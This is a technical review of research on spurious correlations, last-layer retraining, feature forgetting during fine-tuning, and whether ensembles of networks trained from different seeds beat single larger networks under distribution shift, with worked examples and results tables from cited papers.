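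With some robust methods, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. But after the output layer was retrained, the final networks did about as well as the versions saved earlier. Longer training had made the output layer rely more on the spurious features, while the core features could still be read from the representation. This is evidence against the idea that networks generally lose core features during training. Some other features did become harder to read, including gender in many of the CelebA networks, even though gender was correlated with the label.

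These experiments show that the robust methods didn't produce better core features than ordinary training, but that doesn't mean the ordinary features were the best available. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds with ConvNext, a larger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so better pretraining did improve the features considerably.

Pretraining also makes Waterbirds a weaker test of what a network learns during training. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted a new output layer, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% before they retrained the last layer and 53.9% after. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, evidently too few for a network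 to learn good bird features from them alone. CelebA is better evidence for their view, because retraining the last layer there raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% without pretraining.

### When the core feature is noisier

In the Waterbirds training data, the core feature always matches the label, while the background disagrees with it 5% of the time. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) shows that retraining the final layer can fail when the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one in the training data.

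They analyse a simple linear network that predicts a number $y$ from a core and a spurious feature. During training, each feature gives $y$ plus or minus some random noise, with standard deviations $\eta_{core}$ and $\eta_{spu}$. The lowest training loss comes from a weighted average of the two, as it would with two imperfect thermometers. The weight on the core feature is

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2}.$$

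If the core noise is half the spurious noise, $\alpha$ is 0.8. If it is twice the spurious noise, $\alpha$ is 0.2.

Suppose the network's representation contains only this average. In the test data, the spurious feature carries no information about $y$ and only adds noise. The new output layer has to multiply the average by $1/\alpha$ to recover the whole core signal, and this also amplifies the noise. The expected squared error is then $1+\eta_{core}^2/\eta_{spu}^2$ times the best possible. Ye and colleagues prove that when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after long training is at most this large, so it is less than twice the optimum. They also prove that the error can be far above the optimum when the core feature is much noisier.

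This means that a feature can survive in a form that is hard to recover. It is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding of separate neurons, because their core feature predicted the label perfectly.

To test the theory on real networks, Ye and colleagues flipped some of the labels, which makes the core feature noisier. They started from ImageNet weights and compared the features before and after training on the new dataset, fitting a new output layer each time. On Waterbirds with correct labels, training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points. With 10% of the labels flipped, training reduced it by 5.5 points, and the harm began by 6%, just above the 5% noise in the background. On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which part was noisier. On CelebA, training still helped slightly with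 10% of the labels flipped.

Because this compares the same network before and after training, it is good evidence that ordinary training can damage useful features a network already has. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues propose freezing some of the pretrained features, chosen without using the labels, and training the rest. On Waterbirds with 10% of labels flipped, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. With correct labels, it did slightly worse, at 94.5% compared with 95.0%.

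### The gaps of 3 and 9 points

Each picture in the Dominoes datasets has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a coat or dress in MNIST-Fashion and a car or truck in MNIST-CIFAR. A new output layer reached 94% on MNIST-Fashion, 3 points below the reference network, and 81% on MNIST-CIFAR, 9 points below. Yang and colleagues attribute these gaps to missing features.

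Part of each gap could instead come from imperfect recovery, because the new output layer learns from a limited sample and its performance depends on how it is fitted. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues lost 5 points when they left out the penalty on the weights. The reference networks may also not be comparable. Yang and colleagues describe them as trained on balanced data, but those that Kirichenko and colleagues describe were trained on pictures with the digit blacked out, which is probably an easier task.

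In the same experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network only on the digits and then fitted a new output layer for the full pictures. This network scored 92.1% on MNIST-Fashion and 61.4% on MNIST-CIFAR. Features learned from digits are thus nearly enough to tell coats from dresses, so MNIST-Fashion is a poor test of whether a network has learned features for clothes. On MNIST-CIFAR, the score of 81% is about 20 points higher than the digit-only network's, so the network trained on the full pictures had learned something about vehicles.

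The 3-point gap is therefore too small to count as evidence of missing features. The 9-point gap probably reflects both weaker vehicle features and imperfect recovery. Fitting the output layer to many more balanced pictures would help to distinguish these causes, since more data should reduce imperfect recovery but would not restore missing features.

Features are more clearly missing when the digit agrees with the label in every training picture instead of 99% of them. A new output layer on MNIST-CIFAR then did about as well as one on the digits-only network. The vehicle was redundant during training, as in Zhang and Bottou's argument, and the network seems to have learned almost nothing about it. But redundancy did not always have this effect. When the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9 instead of a vehicle, the new output layer reached 99%, compared with 92% for the digits-only network.

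### Hidden and erased abilities in language models

For language models, researchers have mostly asked whether fine-tuning erases abilities from pretraining. This question is narrower because it leaves open whether pretraining learned every useful feature. Also, the part of the model that misuses the features may not be the output layer.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves an ability in place and adds a small "wrapper" that changes its result. In one experiment, they pretrained a small model mostly to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could solve the new task by counting the *a*s and adding one. It lost the ability to report the number of *a*s, but after fine-tuning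 with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons largely restored it. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the middle layers. Higher learning rates changed the model more deeply in some cases.

They also fine-tuned models that wrote short children's stories to stop including plot twists, and then trained them to include twists again. Quick relearning alone wouldn't prove that the ability had survived, so they compared these models with one that had seen no twists in pretraining. In one comparison, both models began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the figures were 56% for the model that had once learned twists and 31% for the other. After 300 steps, they were 69% and 44%. Earlier learning had clearly left something useful behind, although the second model had caught up by 3,000 steps.

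Later work extends the idea to other language models. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, attribute many drops in performance to a loss of "task alignment", meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. They found that the first few steps of training on a new task can cause this loss, and that freezing the bottom layers reduces it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists one study in which the losses came mainly from a reduced ability to follow instructions, and another in which forgetting became worse as models grew.

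Some lost abilities return with very little intervention. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work that recovered them with a different prompt, and other work that recovered them with brief training on a few old examples. Recovery through a prompt is stronger evidence that the abilities survived, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. *HyperRepair* (2026) recovers general abilities while keeping the fine-tuned weights frozen, but it adds a new pathway to the network, so some of what it recovers could come from that pathway.

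Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that an ability can be hidden first and erased later. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several ways (six, for example), then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of those expansions (three of the six). The models soon stopped generating the omitted expansions. But when those expansions appeared in the preceding text, the models still interpreted them correctly and predicted what came next almost as well as possible. Replacing a permitted expansion with an omitted one of the same meaning also barely changed the models' internal representations. The ability to interpret the omitted expansions declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

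The time needed to suppress the expansions was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time needed to erase their representations was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. This would be expected if suppression is a steady movement of the weights and erasure is a random drift. After $t$ steps, steady movement covers a distance of about $\eta t$, but random steps mostly cancel and cover only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as long and erasure a hundred times as long, which fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that abilities survive better at low learning rates.

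Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. They found that weight decay speeds up the erasure, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays or prevents it. Their slow stage closely resembles the process Zhang and Bottou propose, in which noise and weight decay gradually remove features that no longer reduce the training error. At least in these models, both accounts of forgetting are correct, and which one applies depends on how long fine-tuning lasts.

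## The case for combining networks that differ only in their random seed

Suppose ten features each predict the label perfectly in the training data, and a network uses only one of them. Its random seed determines which one. In new data, three of the ten features are always zero. A single network fails if it uses one of these three, which has a probability of 30%. An ensemble instead averages the scores of four networks trained with different seeds. A network that uses a zeroed feature adds nothing to the average, so the ensemble fails only if all four networks use zeroed features. If their choices are independent, the probability of this is $0.3^4$, or 0.81%.

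The gain is smaller if the three features reverse sign, so that they point to the wrong label. A majority vote of five networks then fails whenever at least three of them use reversed features, which has a probability of

$$\binom{5}{3}\,0.3^3\,0.7^2+\binom{5}{4}\,0.3^4\,0.7+0.3^5\approx 0.163.$$

Voting thus cuts the risk from 30% to 16.3%. If six of the ten features reversed, voting would raise the risk from 60% to 68%. If every seed led to the same feature, an ensemble of any size would fail as often as one network.

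Concatenation works better with reversed features when labelled examples from the new data are available. A classifier trained on them can give a reversed feature a negative weight, which makes the feature as useful as before.

A single network that gave all ten features equal weight would never fail in the cases with three bad features, because the other seven would outweigh them. Combining networks is therefore worthwhile only if one training run doesn't produce such a network and different seeds lead to different features.

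### Why different seeds can learn different features

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains how this could happen with "multi-view" data, in which several features are each enough to identify a class. A car, for example, can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs show all three, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

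In the simplest version there are two classes with two features each. Both of its features are present at full strength in 80% of a class's examples, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%. Training then goes as follows:

1. The network quickly learns one feature for each class. The random initial weights determine which, with equal chances.
2. These features are enough to classify 90% of the training examples, namely all those with both features and half of those with one. As the margins on these examples grow, they almost stop contributing to the gradient.
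3. The other 10% are too few to teach the network the missing features. It memorises them instead, using the random noise in each example.

The network ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data. A network trained from another seed reaches the same accuracy but may learn different features. With five networks, the chance that all of them learn the same one of a given class's two features is 1 in 16. An ensemble whose members together cover both features of every class classifies all the data correctly.

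Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks and many classes. If a small share $\mu$ of the examples have only one of their class's features at full strength, a single network's error is between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, while a large enough ensemble's error is at most $0.01\mu$. The theorem concerns new examples from the training distribution, but the same reasoning suggests a larger benefit under distribution shift. If half the examples in the new data had only one of their features, a single network in the simple version would get 25% wrong, while an ensemble with all the features would get none wrong.

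The mechanism resembles gradient starvation, but here the two features are equally strong, so which one a network learns depends on its random seed. When one feature is much easier to learn, as the background may be in pictures of birds, most networks will presumably learn that one whatever their seed. Combining them then helps little, because most of them miss the same feature.

Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that real images have several views. They trained networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, on the output of a fixed intermediate layer. When they gave each network only an eighth of that layer's channels, single networks' accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but an ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. When the inputs were random numbers without multiple views, ensembles generally did no better than single networks. This is evidence against the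 idea that ensembles work merely by averaging out random differences between training runs, since those differences were larger on the random inputs.

The alternatives that different seeds produce needn't be equally good. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Only the initial weights and the order of the data differed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

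The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%, so an ensemble of five models chosen at random would include at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. The good models had better representations. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal representation of one of the best, the poor models' accuracy rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to reproduce its predictions didn't help.

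Larger language models also vary with the seed, though less. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten versions of Pythia-410M, a public language model with 410 million weights, that differed only in their pretraining seed. Their accuracy on questions that required combining two separately learned facts ranged from 30% to 54%.

### Four small networks against one large one

An ensemble is larger than any of its members, so a fair test must compare it with a larger single network. Zhang and Bottou trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds and concatenated their features. They froze these features and fitted a new linear classifier for each of three other image collections. The table gives the percent accuracy and the number of features as a multiple of one ResNet-50's.

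| Network | Weights (millions) | Features | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 1 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 | 90.57 |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 93.9 | 2 | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 | 90.86 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 4 | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 | 92.13 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained jointly | 94 | 4 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 | 90.61 |
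| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 | 4 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 | 93.09 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 | 10 | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 | 93.75 |

The double-width network has as many weights as four ResNet-50s but only half as many features. The quadruple-width network has as many features as the four ResNet-50s but four times as many weights. The jointly trained network matches the four separately trained ones in both weights and features, because it has the same four branches and differs only in training them all in a single run. The experiment therefore controls for both size and width.

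The four separately trained networks beat all three of these on every new task. On iNaturalist, they led the first by 9.2 points, the second by 7.8 and the third by 4.7. On ImageNet itself, the widest network slightly outperformed even ten concatenated networks, which fits Zhang and Bottou's theorem that well-trained representations carry equivalent information about their training distribution. Extra depth didn't close the gap on new tasks either. A single ResNet-152, which is much deeper than a ResNet-50, reached 39.7% on iNaturalist, while two concatenated ResNet-50s reached 43.3%.

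Separate training accounts for only part of the gain, however. On iNaturalist, the jointly trained network was 4.0 points better than one ResNet-50, so nearly half of the 8.6-point gain from four separate networks may come from giving the classifier more features. The corresponding share was less than a fifth on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet the jointly trained network was no better than one ResNet-50.

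The results also depend on how the networks were pretrained. Zhang and Bottou repeated the comparison with SwAV, a method that trains on images without labels. The network that was twice as wide reached 47.6% on iNaturalist, compared with 42.4% for one ordinary ResNet-50. Five concatenated networks reached 49.1%, but had a quarter more weights than the wide one. With SimSiam, another method that uses no labels, four jointly trained networks reached 64.4% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the 63.1% for four trained separately. Large single networks may therefore transfer poorly partly because they were trained to predict ImageNet's labels. Training on labels can leave out features that don't help to separate the classes, whereas these other methods may encourage a wider range of features.

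### Why one branch does nearly all the work

Only one of the four jointly trained branches learned good features, probably because of gradient starvation between branches. The output layer adds up the branches' contributions, so when one branch begins to classify examples correctly, the others receive a smaller gradient. The gradient that reaches a branch's features is also proportional to the output layer's weights on them, so a branch that acquires large weights early learns faster. A small initial lead can therefore grow until the other branches receive almost no gradient.

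*Modality Competition* (2022) proves that something similar happens in simplified networks with a separate branch for each kind of input, such as images and sound. Every kind of input contains features that identify the class, but only one branch quickly learns its feature, and the others stay close to their random initial weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks trained jointly can do worse than a single network. On CIFAR-100, one ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 71.7%, ten trained separately and averaged had 76.9%, and ten trained jointly had 68.9%. When they repeated the test with models that had fixed features and learned only the weights on them, joint training did better than separate training, with 74.7% against 73.3% in one test on CIFAR-10. Joint training therefore isn't harmful in general, but it seems to do harm when the networks still have to learn their features.

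Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, propose a different explanation. They compared separate and joint training on ImageNet for eight architectures, and separate training won every time, by 4 to 14 points. The loss of an ensemble equals the average loss of its members minus the spread, which measures how much they differ:

$$\mathcal{L}(\bar f,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}(f_i,y)-\text{spread}.$$

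Joint training minimises the ensemble's loss, so it rewards spread. But networks can increase their spread without learning anything. Suppose the right answer is 5 and two networks predict 2 and 8. Each has a squared error of 9, but their average is 5, so the spread is 9 and the ensemble's loss is 0. Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion". On new data, the errors cancel less well, and the ensemble does worse.

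Collusion alone can't explain the weak branches in Zhang and Bottou's experiment, because fitting a new classifier to each branch would have removed any opposing errors that came only from the output layer. The branches still did so badly after this that their features must have been poor. Collusion and poor features may both occur in practice, and which matters more probably depends on how the branches are joined.

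The same problem arises in fine-tuning. If a single run fine-tunes all the concatenated networks together, one may again improve fast enough to leave the others with little to learn. Zhang and Bottou avoid this with what they call two-stage fine-tuning:

1. Pretrain several networks separately, with different seeds.
2. Fine-tune each network separately on the new task.
3. Freeze the networks, concatenate their features and train one new output layer.

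Each network is trained separately on the whole task, so what one learns cannot reduce another's gradient. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning of the same ImageNet networks.

| Network | Fine-tuning | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 64.19 | 85.58 |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | Ordinary | 66.72 | 87.13 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | Ordinary | 66.99 | 87.95 |
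| Four concatenated ResNet-50s | Ordinary | 64.54 | 86.54 |
| Four concatenated ResNet-50s | Two-stage | 68.42 | 88.00 |

With ordinary fine-tuning in a single run, the four pretrained networks lost nearly all of their advantage and were hardly better than one on iNaturalist. Two-stage fine-tuning preserved some of that advantage. Averaging the predictions of the separately fine-tuned networks worked almost as well as concatenating their features, which suggests that the separate runs matter more than the final classifier.

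However, the lead over the network twice as wide shrank from 9.2 points to 1.7 on iNaturalist. Fine-tuning lets a single network learn features that it lacked, and iNaturalist has hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs to learn them from. Concatenation should help most when there is too little labelled data to learn the missing features.

*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) describes a similar remedy for networks with several kinds of input. The method trains each branch alone before training them together, so that each starts joint training with useful features. Unlike Zhang and Bottou's method, it doesn't freeze the branches before combining them.

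### The same total amount of training

Yang and colleagues asked whether an ensemble is still worthwhile when its members share a fixed amount of training. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 450,000 steps and compared it with groups of networks trained for 400,000 steps in total. As before, they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on each dataset.

| Networks | Steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
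|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 | 91.2 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 | 92.7 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 92.8 |

Five briefly trained networks scored 12.5 points higher on iNaturalist than one network trained for longer with the same total training compute, and did nearly as well on ImageNet. This favors the five networks when training is the main expense. However, they take more compute to run, and they give the new classifier five times as many features to use.

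The experiment also changes both group size and the amount of training per network, since the networks in larger groups had less training. Long training on ImageNet may itself make features less useful for other tasks. The single network's results hint at this, as it did better than Zhang and Bottou's ResNet-50 on ImageNet (78.4% compared with 75.6%) but worse on iNaturalist (33.7% compared with 37.9%). But Yang and colleagues also used a different optimiser, which could be the cause.

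The obvious control is a single network trained for 80,000 steps. A score of about 34% on iNaturalist would mean that shorter training explains none of the gain, while 40% would mean that it explains about half. A second control would combine five networks trained for the full 450,000 steps each, to measure what combination adds without shortening the training. Yang and colleagues report neither result. However, their published code comes with a list of saved networks that includes five from full-length runs and five from 80,000-step runs, so both controls would require training only some linear classifiers.

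Until someone does this, Zhang and Bottou's results offer a rough comparison, because their networks all had the same amount of training. Going from one network to four raised their accuracy by 8.6 points on iNaturalist and 5.0 on CIFAR-100. The corresponding gains in the fixed-compute test were 9.2 and 5.8 points. Combining networks could therefore account for most of the improvement up to four networks. The gain from a fifth network is harder to explain. It added 3.3 points on iNaturalist, while Zhang and Bottou gained only 3.1 by going from four networks to ten. Shorter training may have contributed to the fifth network's gain, or the gain may be chance.

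### Recognising tumours in another hospital's images

The tests so far used new classes and required labelled examples of them. Camelyon17 tests a more practical kind of shift, in which the task stays the same but the hospital changes. The task is to tell whether the centre of a microscope image of tissue contains a tumour. The images come from five hospitals, whose equipment and procedures may differ. Models train on 302,436 images from three hospitals and are tested on 85,054 images from a fourth. The fifth hospital's images are available for choosing settings.

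Zhang and Bottou trained networks with different seeds, concatenated their features and fitted a new output layer, using only images from the three training hospitals. The table shows accuracy at the test hospital when they also chose the settings using only images from those three hospitals. The table includes Bonsai, a method designed to find new features.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over five runs |
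|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 66.6 | 9.8 |
| Two concatenated networks | 74.3 | 8.0 |
| Five concatenated networks | 75.0 | 2.7 |
| Twenty concatenated networks | 76.5 | 0.5 |
| Bonsai, two rounds | 78.2 | 2.6 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from adding the second network, but it took more networks to make the results consistent. Consistency matters because a hospital that trained a single network could easily get one much worse than average and might not find out from its own images. The experiment doesn't include a single larger network, so it can't show that an ensemble is the best use of the extra weights.

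*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) introduces a method called Bonsai. It starts with an ordinary network and divides the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then trains a second network from scratch to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the higher loss. In the bird example, a first network that used only the background would be wrong about every bird in an unusual place. A second network that did the same would have a very high loss on those birds, so it has to learn another feature, such as their shape. After a set number of these rounds, Bonsai trains one network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones.

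On Camelyon17, the networks from the first and second rounds had accuracies of 66.6% and 73.2% at the test hospital. Training only a new output layer on the frozen features of the network that reproduced both gave 78.2%, so the two rounds had evidently found different useful features. When Zhang and colleagues let ordinary training change these features, accuracy fell to 72.8%, which is further evidence that a single run can damage a rich representation. A third round found weaker features, with an accuracy of 61.8%, and adding them reduced the final accuracy to 72.9%. More diversity is therefore not always better, at least when one network of fixed size has to represent all the features.

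Bonsai's final network is also no larger than an ordinary one, while all twenty concatenated networks must run on every image. Its main advantage over a seed ensemble should appear when one feature is so easy to learn that every seed relies on it, as with colour in Colored MNIST, the coloured digits described earlier. Ordinary training reached 27.3% accuracy on the test images. With frozen Bonsai features, six training methods designed for distribution shift reached between 68.4% and 70.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using the test images. An output layer trained in the ordinary way on the same features reached only 35.6%, because it still gave colour too much weight.

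Bonsai has the opposite weakness when features are completely redundant. It forms its second group from the examples that the first network misclassifies, so it stops if the first network makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that further search is unnecessary in that case, because the first network's features already work perfectly in all the training environments. But in the example with ten interchangeable features, the first network would be perfect on the training data and still fail 30% of the time on the new data. Training more networks with different seeds would reduce that risk.

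## The case that one larger network does as well

On Camelyon17, an ensemble recognised tumours in a new hospital's images better than one of its networks did alone, but a single larger network might have done just as well. Abe and colleagues argue that this is usually the case. They accept that an ensemble is more accurate than its individual members on shifted data, but it is also more accurate on ordinary data. They find that a single network that matches the ensemble on ordinary data, which a larger network can do, also matches it on shifted data.

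### The line that single networks follow

If researchers plot many classifiers' accuracy on a shifted dataset against their accuracy on the original test set, the points often fall close to a line. Let $g(a)$ be the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a network with in-distribution accuracy $a$. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\text{effective robustness}=a_{\text{out}}-g(a_{\text{in}}).$$

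Scores from Abe and colleagues give a small example. The original data are CIFAR-10, and the shifted data are CIFAR-10.1, a later set of pictures collected by the same procedure. WideResNet-18 scored 92.77% on CIFAR-10 and 84.61% on CIFAR-10.1, and a wider version scored 94.28% and 86.26%. On the line through these two results, each extra point on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 1.09 points on CIFAR-10.1. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks scored 94.26% on CIFAR-10, for which the line predicts 86.24% on CIFAR-10.1. The ensemble scored 86.10%, so its effective robustness is −0.14 points. This is indistinguishable from zero, since the wider network's score varied by about 0.17 points.

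Two networks are too few to establish a line, so Abe and colleagues used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures and 78 existing ImageNet networks, each with a different architecture. They also trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five seeds each, and combined networks of the same architecture four at a time. The shifted data included CIFAR-10.1, its ImageNet counterpart ImageNetV2, and CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet. It also included copies of the original test pictures with added blur, fog or noise.

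They fitted one line to the single networks and another to the ensembles. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the two lines nearly coincided, and each explained more than 99% of the variation in its group. For CINIC-10, the lines explained less of the variation, 88% for single networks and 85% for ensembles, but again the ensembles did no better than single networks of the same in-distribution accuracy. The result was the same when they replaced accuracy with measures that also account for how confident a prediction is.

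Abe and colleagues also combined networks with different architectures but similar accuracy, because networks with the same architecture might be too alike for an ensemble to show a benefit. The mixed-architecture ensembles fell on the line as well.

The evidence is weaker for the most heavily corrupted images, where single networks' results don't follow a clear trend, so there is little to compare an ensemble with. Abe and colleagues also matched networks by accuracy, not by size or compute, so they don't show that the larger network needs less compute. They acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and they say the choice depends on the budget.

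### Disagreement as a warning sign

People also use ensembles to find out which predictions to doubt. The members all fit the same training data, so their predictions should agree on familiar pictures and differ on unfamiliar ones. A single network makes only one prediction per picture, so it has no such disagreement to measure. This seems to give ensembles an advantage that a larger network can't match.

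Abe and colleagues measure a prediction's uncertainty as $U=1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. It is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then has two parts:

$$U(\bar f)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(f)}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[U(f)]}_{\text{members' average uncertainty}}.$$

Suppose one member gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, with the rest going to "waterbird". Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's probability is 0.7 and its uncertainty is 0.42, so disagreement between the members contributes the remaining 0.08.

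Disagreement rose on shifted data, as people had expected, but the individual members also became less certain. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted pictures on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the amount of disagreement was almost the same, usually within a few percent. Disagreement therefore carried little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. This result wasn't inevitable, because in a small demonstration with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps track of many possible functions at once, the variance was much higher away from the training data even after the same adjustment for uncertainty.

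They also asked whether ensembles and larger networks improve on the same pictures. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and one wider network scored nearly the same overall, and their gains over a single ResNet-18 correlated at 0.81 across CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.76 across CIFAR-10.1. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both gains are measured against the same ResNet-18, and a picture that it gets badly wrong leaves room for both to improve. The comparison with controls is more convincing, because the ensemble's gains resembled the larger network's about as closely as two equally good ensembles' gains resembled each other.

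### Why the two camps can both be right

Zhang and Bottou's results seem to contradict the claim that one larger network does as well. Four networks concatenated did about as well as a very wide network on ImageNet but much better on iNaturalist. If we extended the idea of effective robustness to new tasks, the concatenated networks would have a lot of it.

The difference is in the output layer. Abe and colleagues keep every member's output weights, so a feature can help on the shifted data only as far as the original training gave it weight. Zhang and Bottou's new output layer can use features that the old classes hardly needed. The same four networks could therefore lie exactly on Abe and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 and still provide a better representation for iNaturalist. The two results don't conflict on new tasks, because Abe and colleagues didn't test any.

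Disagreement remains about shifts that keep the task the same but disable particular features. In the earlier example with ten interchangeable features, an ensemble of four is no better than a single network on the training distribution but fails far less often on the new data. That would be effective robustness without refitting. Abe and colleagues found no effective robustness, so either different seeds mostly lead to the same features or the shifts they tested seldom disable a feature outright. The second explanation is plausible for ImageNetV2, whose creators repeated ImageNet's procedure for building the dataset. Camelyon17 is a harsher shift, but testing this on it would require larger single networks that match the ensembles' accuracy on images from the training hospitals.

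### Language models that run out of text

When training data are scarce, enlarging a single network may not be enough to match an ensemble. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by a team at Stanford, examines language models trained on only 200 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one) with no limit on compute. The team studies this case because the compute spent on pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

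The team measured loss on held-out text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so an average of 3.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.2%.

They trained single models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the usual weight decay, the largest model did worse than the next largest. With much stronger weight decay, and with the learning rate and number of passes over the data tuned for each size, every increase in size helped. The losses fitted the curve

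$$L(N)=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. The second term is the loss that a larger model could still remove, about 0.17 at 300 million weights and 0.04 at 1.4 billion. It vanishes as $N$ grows, so the projected limit for a single model is 3.43.

For ensembles, the team kept each member at 300 million weights and increased the number of members, $K$, averaging their raw scores for each possible next token. The gap between the loss and its projected limit shrank roughly as $1/K$. One member had a loss of 3.57 and the projected limit was 3.34, so the curve is approximately $3.34+0.23/K$, or 3.42 for three members. Both this estimate and the measured loss for three members are lower than the projected limit for a single model of any size.

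The best settings for one model weren't the best for an ensemble. With twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay, each member overfitted more. A single member had a loss of 3.71, but an ensemble of eight reached 3.32, and the projected limit fell to 3.27.

| What grows without limit | Projected loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-weight members, each tuned to do well alone | 3.34 |
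| Number of 300-million-weight members, tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both the number of members and their size | 3.17 |

These limits are extrapolations. The curve for single models has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only four model sizes. Repeating the runs with other seeds moved the estimated limits by at most 0.02, much less than the gap between 3.43 and 3.34, but that doesn't test whether the curve holds beyond 1.4 billion weights. The largest model also had only 16 layers, compared with 24 in the next largest, because the team had used preset shapes without noticing the change. A better shape might have lowered the limit for single models. Small members also don't suffice, since the projected limit for ensembles of models with 150 million weights was worse than 3.43.

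The team suggests that the members learn different features, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory. The results fit a simpler explanation at least as well. Models trained for many passes over a small dataset pick up random errors, and averaging $K$ models shrinks these errors roughly as $1/K$. That would also explain why the more overfitted members made the better ensemble.

The held-out text comes from the same collection as the training text, so the losses don't directly measure performance under distribution shift. They do limit the sceptical argument, because in this setting a single model of any size, trained in the usual way, couldn't be expected to match the ensemble even on in-distribution text.

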